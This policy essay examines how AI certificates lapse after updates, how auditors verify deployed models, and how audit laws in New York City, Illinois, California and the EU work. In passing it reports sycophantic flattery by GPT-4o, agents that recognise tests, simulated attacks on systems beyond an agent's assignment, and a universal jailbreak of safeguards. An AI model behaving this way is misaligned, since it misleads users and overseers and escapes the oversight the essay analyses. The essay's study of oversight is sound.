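Updates can also surprise the developers who make them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new version had done well in its standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A certifier relying on the same tests would have made the same mistake.

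A model can also start to misbehave while its weights stay the same. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. xAI blamed a change to the surrounding code, which added old instructions to the system prompt and was live for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not the cause. If xAI's account is right, an auditor who checked only the weights would have missed the change.

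Many updates fix faults, and a rule that discouraged them could leave a known weakness in place. The evidence here does not show that most updates are dangerous, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Ten examples or a few lines of instructions can matter more than months of routine work.

### Eleven weeks and three new models

METR's study of whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated used data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about 11 weeks. During that time, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of that month. METR needed new models because it was measuring the pace of change, but the releases would have been a serious problem for an auditor trying to certify the model that customers were using in August.

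If an audit takes *A* weeks and starts on the day of release, and the developer replaces the model after *V* weeks, the model has a certificate for this share of its life:

(*V* − *A*) / *V*

If an 11-week audit starts when a model is released and the model lasts 16 weeks, the results are available for the last five weeks, or 31% of the model's life. If the model lasts ten weeks, the audit finishes too late. A two-week audit would make results available for 88% of the 16 weeks, but the auditor would have less time to design tests or follow up odd results. Starting before release would help, though outside evaluators have had from zero to just over 20 working days before a launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

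Updates also reset the count of failure-free trials. To show a yearly risk below 1%, 300 copies of the coding agent had to work for a year without a serious failure. If the developer updated the agent every month, the copies would complete only 25 combined years of work on each version, enough to show a yearly risk below 12%. An update could make the agent less reliable, so an auditor could add up the results of several versions only with good evidence that the later ones fail no more often than the earlier ones.

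### Four rules for when a certificate lapses

Under the strictest rule, any change cancels the certificate. This would have stopped Boeing from relying on the old safety assessment after it redesigned MCAS, and nobody could argue that a change was too small to report. But correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would also cancel the certificate. Companies would soon put off security fixes or stop applying for certificates.

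Under a second rule, the certifier approves certain changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, through predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

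This suits routine updates well, but the plan must compare each new version with the one the certifier examined. If a plan let each update be up to 20% riskier than the version before it, then after twelve updates, the number of 737 variants up to the MAX, the risk could be nearly nine times the original (1.2¹²), even though every update followed the plan.

Under a third rule, in the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes the provider set out in advance, so the EU rule includes a version of the FDA's. Under Article 44, a certificate from a notified body lasts at most four or five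 years, depending on the type of system, unless renewed. The body must suspend, withdraw or restrict it earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct this in time.

It is hard to decide which changes count as substantial. A provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, but the provider first decides which changes those are. Boeing's employees similarly had to judge whether MCAS was new, and they knew that one answer would cost the company more. Betley and colleagues' result also suggests that an honest provider could get this wrong, because few people would have expected training a model on bad code to change its answers to questions about humanity.

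Brundage and colleagues propose the fourth rule in their plan for frontier AI audits. An audit's findings would come with stated assumptions and conditions, and would lapse automatically when an important one no longer held. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as a company's governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system continuously. Under this rule, whether an approval lapses depends on whether the reasons for it still hold, not on the size of the change. However, the rule can only protect against the failure of assumptions that somebody wrote down and kept checking. Boeing had recorded its assumption about pilots' reaction times, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had adequately reviewed such assumptions as MCAS changed.

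### The same agent in an office and a hospital

In a hypothetical case, an agent is certified to sort email, book meetings and update files in an office without asking for approval. A hospital buys it, fine-tunes it on 5,000 of the hospital's own letters, gives it access to patients' records and lets it cancel appointments. The following table shows how each rule would apply to this case and two simpler ones.

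| Certificate rule | Office corrects a typo in the system prompt | Hospital uses the agent unaltered | Hospital fine-tunes the agent and adds tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses with any change to the product | Lapses | Stays valid | Lapses |
| Covers changes agreed in advance | Stays valid if the plan allows such edits | New approval, because the use is new | New approval |
| Lapses with a substantial modification | Stays valid | New assessment, if the use is high-risk | New assessment, if the use is high-risk |
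| Lapses when a stated assumption fails | Stays valid, unless the exact prompt is an assumption | Lapses if the assumptions limit the setting | Lapses if they limit the setting, weights or tools |

The strictest rule gives the wrong result in the middle case. Nobody has altered the agent, so its certificate stays valid, even though a wrongly deleted message might now be a patient's test result. To correct this, the certified product would have to include the setting.

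An agreed plan might reasonably let the vendor fine-tune the agent for another office and run a fixed set of tests afterwards. It could not cover use in the hospital under the FDA's approach, because that would be a new intended use. The tests would also have to cover behaviour unrelated to the new letters, or they would miss the kind of side effect that Betley and colleagues found.

The EU rule depends on what the hospital wants the agent to do. An agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency would count as high-risk. One that only books appointments may not, and then the Act would not require this kind of assessment. If the hospital gives an ordinary office agent the job of ranking patients, Article 25 makes the hospital responsible as the system's provider. That puts the duty on the organisation that chose the new use, but it may know much less about the model than the developer does.

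Listing assumptions on the certificate works best for the move to the hospital, if the auditor chose them well. The office agent's certificate might assume that the agent sees no health data, that an employee can undo any of its actions within a day, and that its weights match the tested ones. None of these holds at the hospital. But the auditor might not list a less obvious assumption, that people affected by a mistake will question it. An office colleague who gets a strange message will probably ask about it, while a patient whose appointment disappears may go untreated.

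For reduced oversight, the fourth rule seems the best starting point, with an agreed plan for routine updates and a fixed expiry date measured in months. The company should also report every change to the certifier, even those it considers trivial, so that it does not decide alone which ones matter. A lapsed certificate must also restrict what the system is allowed to do. If an update cancels the coding agent's certificate at 2 a.m., the agent should automatically lose permission to deploy changes until an engineer is available to review them. This condition should be part of the original approval, given while the company still has reviewers.

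### Is the deployed model the one that was tested?

All four rules require an outsider to know when something has changed. For weights, the basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. The auditor records the hash of the tested weights and later compares it with the hash of the weights in use.

The comparison depends on the auditor's access, because a company could show the auditor the correct file and run another one. Brundage and colleagues already expect auditors to check the model's identity at the second of their four Assurance Levels, and hardware could make that check stronger. Some chips can measure the software and weights they load and sign the result with a key built in by the chip maker. An outsider can then verify the signature remotely. However, researchers with physical access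 to the machines have broken such protections, and the audited company or its cloud provider has the same access.

A hash of the weights is also a poor guide to whether a system's behaviour has changed. Developers often round a model's numbers to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely but may hardly affect behaviour. The hash stays the same if somebody rewrites the system prompt or gives the agent a new password. The auditor would also need to record the prompt, tools, permissions and filters, and even then the documents the agent reads will change every day.

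An auditor can also compare a model's answers with those of the tested version, which requires no access to the company's machines. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to copies run from Meta's published weights. Answers from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of the copies. The reason may often have been harmless, such as rounding, but customers were not getting exactly the model named. For a model with secret weights, the auditor would need a stored copy of the tested version or a large set of its answers.

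Statistical comparison finds broad differences much more easily than rare ones. If the tested agent asks permission before deleting a file 99% of the time and the deployed one asks 97% of the time, an auditor needs about 760 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the deployed agent misbehaves only after a phrase that occurs in one request out of 100,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 random requests has a 90% chance of never triggering the misbehavior.

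The developer might also recognise the auditor's account and serve the auditor the tested model while giving other customers a different one. Auditors could avoid this by sending prompts through ordinary customers' accounts at unpredictable times. METR (2024) raises the related worry that a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the evaluators' particular tasks. If so, a mismatch between the tested and deployed models could be the first sign that the original evaluation was invalid.

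An agent with the same weights, prompt and tools as the tested one can still behave differently, either because it recognised the test or because months of notes from earlier work have given it information that no tester supplied. In the hospital's case, the auditor would have to watch what the agent does with patients' appointments as well as confirm that it is the agent that was tested.

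## Laws on AI audits in New York City, Illinois, California and the EU

Most laws on AI audits are too new for anyone to know how well they work. The exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. The city has enforced it since July 2023.

### New York City's hiring audits

An employer in New York City may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post the audit publicly and tell candidates about the software, or face fines, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

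The audit centres on a figure that the auditor calculates for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 can keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

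The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good candidates. A program that chose names at random would score close to 1, so such a score gives an employer no reason to let the software work without a recruiter. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) discusses further limits of the required tests, including which demographic groups they cover and how reliable the data are. The city's rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

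Few employers published the required documents. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents. The students found audits from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. One possible reason is that employers with worse results decided that they were exempt and did not publish their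 audits.

### Why so few employers complied

The law applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters glance at every application can argue that it does none of these. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

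Local Law 144 is relevant to reduced oversight because it requires an audit roughly when a recruiter's judgement stops being decisive. But the employer decides whether it has reached that point, and it can avoid the audit by keeping a recruiter who approves whatever the software suggests. A law that required an audit before a company reduced oversight would have the same weakness unless somebody else checked how much oversight was left.

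The city's enforcement was weak too. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called it "ineffective" in December 2025 after a review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints about the software, and city operators correctly routed only three of the state auditors' 12 test calls.

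Complaints are lacking because candidates learn about the software mainly from the notice that a law-abiding employer posts. Those who could complain about a missing notice therefore usually don't know there is anything to complain about. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing.

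Weak enforcement was probably a bigger problem than the size of the fines. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but each day of use counts separately, so 250 working days could cost an employer about $375,000. Employers have little reason to fear even that if they expect nobody to check. The city has promised improvements.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois avoids some of this uncertainty by using numerical thresholds to define who needs an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates,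 had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's safety duties, but does not have to judge whether a model is safe. The developer's main safety duty is to publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework," which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains how the developer will respond when a model reaches one. The framework must also address the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

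Suppose a developer commits in its framework to keeping an engineer's sign-off until its monitor catches 99% of simulated attacks. If the developer drops the sign-off at 95%, the auditor can report a violation. If the developer had committed to only 90%, dropping the sign-off at 95% would comply, and the auditor would have no other standard in the Act by which to object. The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The coding agent's $20 million failure would be far too small to qualify.

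The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while being a major customer. The auditor also needs proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. However, no state body examines auditors before they start.

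Auditors have a right to see all the materials they reasonably need, unredacted, which is an improvement on arrangements that depend on an invitation. But the developer can make them work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Hugging Face investigators would have struggled to learn the agents' jargon without notes.

The Act does less to help auditors learn from staff. It protects safety employees who report dangers or violations to state officials, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not list auditors among the protected recipients. An employee who had followed the dismissals at OpenAI might still hesitate to tell an auditor that someone had switched off a monitor.

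The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that might threaten security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

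A bad report does not stop the developer from training, releasing or using a model. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same maximums apply to a developer that skips the audit, so its first fine would be no more than the likely price of a moderately thorough audit. OpenAI is projected to lose more than $3 million every two hours in 2026. Publicity and the duty to explain departures may well influence developers more than the fines.

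Another provision may matter more for reduced oversight. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Officials could therefore learn about growing risks from internal agents without waiting for a product launch. However, the assessment is the developer's own, and the Act gives officials no power to reject it.

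The Illinois Act also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, which could become relevant if Congress passes the proposed FRONTIER Act.

### California's two tiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors that meet higher standards.

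Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. A study such as METR's work on the pace of research at Anthropic would probably fall outside this definition.

Registration is much easier to obtain than accreditation. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and an account of its methods. The law requires auditors to be competent, but it doesn't require them to pass a test, such as finding planted flaws. The state must announce that registration is not an endorsement.

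The independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois:

- An auditor must turn down work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including systems it helped to design or operate.
- It may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, was employed by the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
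- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while working on the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, they could apply within days of finishing. AI developers are among the most attractive employers in the field, so auditors may be reluctant to upset a company they hope to join.

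The registered auditor must give its report to the company it audited. The report must list gaps in evidence and access, which would help a reader judge how far to trust a clean result, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The state can investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct and can remove it from the registry. But few outsiders will see enough of an audit to know that it was careless, so the state could receive too few complaints, as in New York. The PCAOB, by contrast, regularly inspects auditors of listed companies without waiting for a complaint.

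California's SB 813 lets auditors apply for a voluntary credential as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. The company may pay market rates, but not fees that depend on the result.

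The agency could interpret "operational dependence" narrowly, to mean shared management, but that would leave out the pressure that evaluators describe. A broader interpretation might exclude METR because it relies on AI companies for access and computing credits.

An IVO must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, but not on the results of its audits. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, considering grounds such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor security. An IVO might still keep its credential after an honest, well-documented approval that turned out to be wrong.

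Under earlier drafts of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from any that failed their requirements. The final law dropped this power to certify, along with the strong legal protection that certified developers would have received. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

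Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to put them into effect sooner. Mondaq reports that the agency must now publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. Its article gives two deadlines for the registry, May and December 2027, but either is well before the original 2029 deadline.

The order also asked national experts to help the agency recommend stronger measures to the governor's office by 16 November 2026. These include placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies, having them verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government would verify. The recommendations do not appear to be public.

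*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI policy, came out six days before that deadline but is not presented as the expert group's advice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California should let companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims, and that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The list of contributors also shows how easily people in the field move into AI companies and government. By publication, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's emergency services office.

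Virginia may follow California. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a 2026 Virginia law directs a state commission to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs.

### Notified bodies and external evaluators in the EU

The EU AI Act provides for outside certification of only a minority of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 43, companies assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit. The Act therefore requires less outside checking of hiring software than New York City does. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory.

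Notified bodies assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. A provider that has can choose to assess the system itself. Notified bodies also examine AI in products that already need outside certification under other EU laws, including many medical devices.

When certification is compulsory, the notified body can block an AI system's sale by refusing to certify it. The provider still chooses and pays the body, but the EU AI Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. A provider applying for a biometric certificate must declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. The bodies must also carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself.

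The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to take effect from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As a result, nobody will be able to judge for some time whether notified bodies assess AI better than TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's implants.

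The other route concerns general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable ones to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree to use qualified, independent external evaluators in addition to their own tests, unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, judged by criteria in the code, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it lets companies release models without outside evaluation instead of waiting for an evaluator.

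The developer includes any available reports from the evaluators in its own report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the evaluators can't veto that decision. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in some circumstances. The 2026 delays did not postpone this part of the Act. Its duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

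The EU could have gone further, since its Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of online platforms with more than 45 million EU users.

### What the auditors can block

| Law | Who needs an outside check | Who picks and pays | Standard | Who sees the report | What a bad result blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers whose software largely replaces human judgement | The employer or the software's vendor | Impact ratios, with no minimum | The public sees a summary | Nothing; only a missing audit bars use |
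| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | The developer | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | The public and state officials see a redacted copy | Nothing; the state may seek a fine |
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | The audited company | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The audited company | Nothing |
| EU, notified bodies | Providers of some biometric systems and regulated products | The provider | The AI Act's requirements | The provider, and authorities if they ask | Sale or first use in the EU |
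| EU, code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer | The code and the developer's own risk criteria | The AI Office, as part of the developer's report | Nothing unless the Commission acts |

None of these laws gives an auditor the authority to approve reduced oversight. They would all let the company in the coding example drop its engineer's review without asking anyone, because it doesn't develop a frontier model or use its agent for one of the EU's high-risk purposes.

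A notified body comes closest to having this authority. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, so a body that certifies a face-recognition system also accepts its provisions for human oversight. If the provider later redesigned the system to act with less supervision, the change could count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

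Even there, the notified body could not waive the Act's rule that, for systems that identify people remotely, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The certificate also covers the system as the provider designed it, not how a customer later staffs it. An airport that cut its team of operators from ten to two might break the provider's instructions or its own duties under the Act, but it would not need the body's consent.

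### Minimal compliance and audits for show

Giving auditors more legal authority has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do only the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a legal requirement. This can also make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. Anthropic, for example, already gives METR access that an Illinois auditor might not get. If Anthropic decided the yearly audit was enough, it could hire a less demanding firm and still comply.

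Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, worries that if assessments are voluntary, companies may run tests to reassure the public without really trying to find problems. She believes strong legal requirements can prevent this. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it expects an embarrassing result, which is when outsiders most need to see the evidence.

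New York's experience supports O'Shaughnessy less than it seems to, because most of the employers in the *Null Compliance* study showed no sign of doing even the minimum. The city had let them decide whether the law applied to them and then hardly checked. Gujarat is a better comparison because its audits were compulsory both before and after the experiment. They became much more accurate only under the new rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors.

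Auditors will therefore probably have access that a company can't withdraw only if the law requires it, but the law's minimum requirements must also be strict enough to be useful. Illinois could strengthen its requirements without letting auditors veto reduced oversight. It could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them, have a second team repeat part of each audit, and protect employees who talk to auditors. A veto would also need a standard that the developer had not written for itself, and none of the American laws contains one.

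## Government institutes and private firms as the approving authority

Governments already decide whether airlines may fly a new aircraft and whether doctors may prescribe a new drug, so a public agency is an obvious candidate for approving reduced oversight of AI systems. It could also set the standard that American state laws leave to developers. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, but neither can block a release.

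### The UK institute and CAISI

The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, inside its technology department. No statute gives the institute powers over companies, so it tests the models that developers agree to share. The government said at the start that the institute would not declare any system safe, because the available tests might not justify that verdict. The institute would also not be responsible for a developer's decision to release a model. By 2025, it had more than 100 technical staff, about four times as many as METR lists now.

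Its American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to new models before and after release. The following year, it found a way to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the fault within one business day.

CAISI's position is weak, however. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. METR's donors committed seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months.

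CAISI also lacks a permanent head. In April 2026, the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISI then stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It has since taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

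In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not help an approving authority much if the White House could soften its findings.

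Congress may give CAISI a firmer basis by writing it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to do this in June, and that an earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, and its blueprint for federal regulation combines this with a proposal to override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI may sincerely want AI systems to be better examined and also prefer dealing with one federal examiner rather than fifty state ones.

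### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release it to the public with safeguards against hacking. AISI's experts attacked those safeguards and within six hours found a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting around them.

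OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards before OpenAI released the model. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might work well, but he objected that OpenAI made the final decision and had no obligation to listen to AISI.

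The power to delay the release briefly might have solved this. If testers are equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour, the 3/*n* rule means that 18 hours without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the new safeguards take at least six hours to break on average. Showing that they take at least 60 hours would require 180 hours of testing, or about a week for five people. This estimate is rough, because testers run out of ideas and the original six hours is a single result, but OpenAI could probably have waited a week.

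AISI also studies what agents do without being asked, which is more directly relevant to reduced oversight. Its August and September 2026 findings on frontier agents included simulated attacks on systems outside an agent's assignment. A company about to stop requiring an engineer's sign-off would want to know this, but, like a developer, it can ignore the finding.

### The European Commission's powers

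The European Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 that let it demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model. If the documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code.

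The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

But developers don't need the Commission's consent before they release a model. The Commission has to find a problem and then act on it, whereas an approving authority could withhold its consent until the developer made its case. The Commission's power to restrict sales in Europe also gives it little direct control over agents that a developer uses in its own offices in California, where the developer may reduce oversight long before any release.

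### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would cover such internal use. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts roughly five such companies.

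Each of these developers would have to hire an IVO. California's credential for IVOs is voluntary, but under the bill an IVO would need a federal licence from an Under Secretary of Commerce. It would have access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report simultaneously to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any weaknesses, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. If new information or a change to the model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. This resembles the rule that a certificate lapses when one of its assumptions fails, except that the developer would not automatically lose any permission.

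Unlike the state laws, the bill contains a standard that the developer has not written for itself. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, a model that promised $500 billion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $100 billion. The test also doesn't account for who gets the benefits and who suffers the damage.

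An IVO could not stop a developer from using a model, and the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, by issuing an emergency order, and only if a catastrophic risk was imminent. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could make the restrictions depend on particular safeguards, for example by forbidding internal use of a model unless a person approved its actions. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could also lead to up to ten years in prison.

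This leaves a large gap between an IVO's recommendation and an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. A company could remove human approvals from its internal agents one at a time without any single step creating an imminent catastrophe, so the Secretary might never have grounds to intervene.

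The bill would hold IVOs accountable mainly through their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed the standard, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would apply even if the IVO had made an honest mistake. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings. But each developer would hire its own IVO, so an IVO would have to weigh the risk of losing its licence against that of losing its client.

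Victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. An IVO that carelessly overlooked a hidden flaw would be immune, and so would one whose error caused only financial losses, however large.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, but the bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By the end of that month, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would let stricter state laws stand and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build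 their successors. She would have to reintroduce the bill next year, but she may have a better chance then because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

### Legal powers, secrets and pay

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems from other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical audits that need access to a model's internals, because the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, security and tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the US might need hundreds of employees for this work, while CAISI's budget would pay for 40 at $250,000 each, including overheads.

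The best argument for a public body is that a legislature can give it powers that no contract provides. Such a body could enter a company without its consent, compel staff to answer questions and enforce a refusal of approval. A private body can exercise these powers only if the state delegates them. AISI and CAISI mostly lack them, so they depend on developers' goodwill much as METR does.

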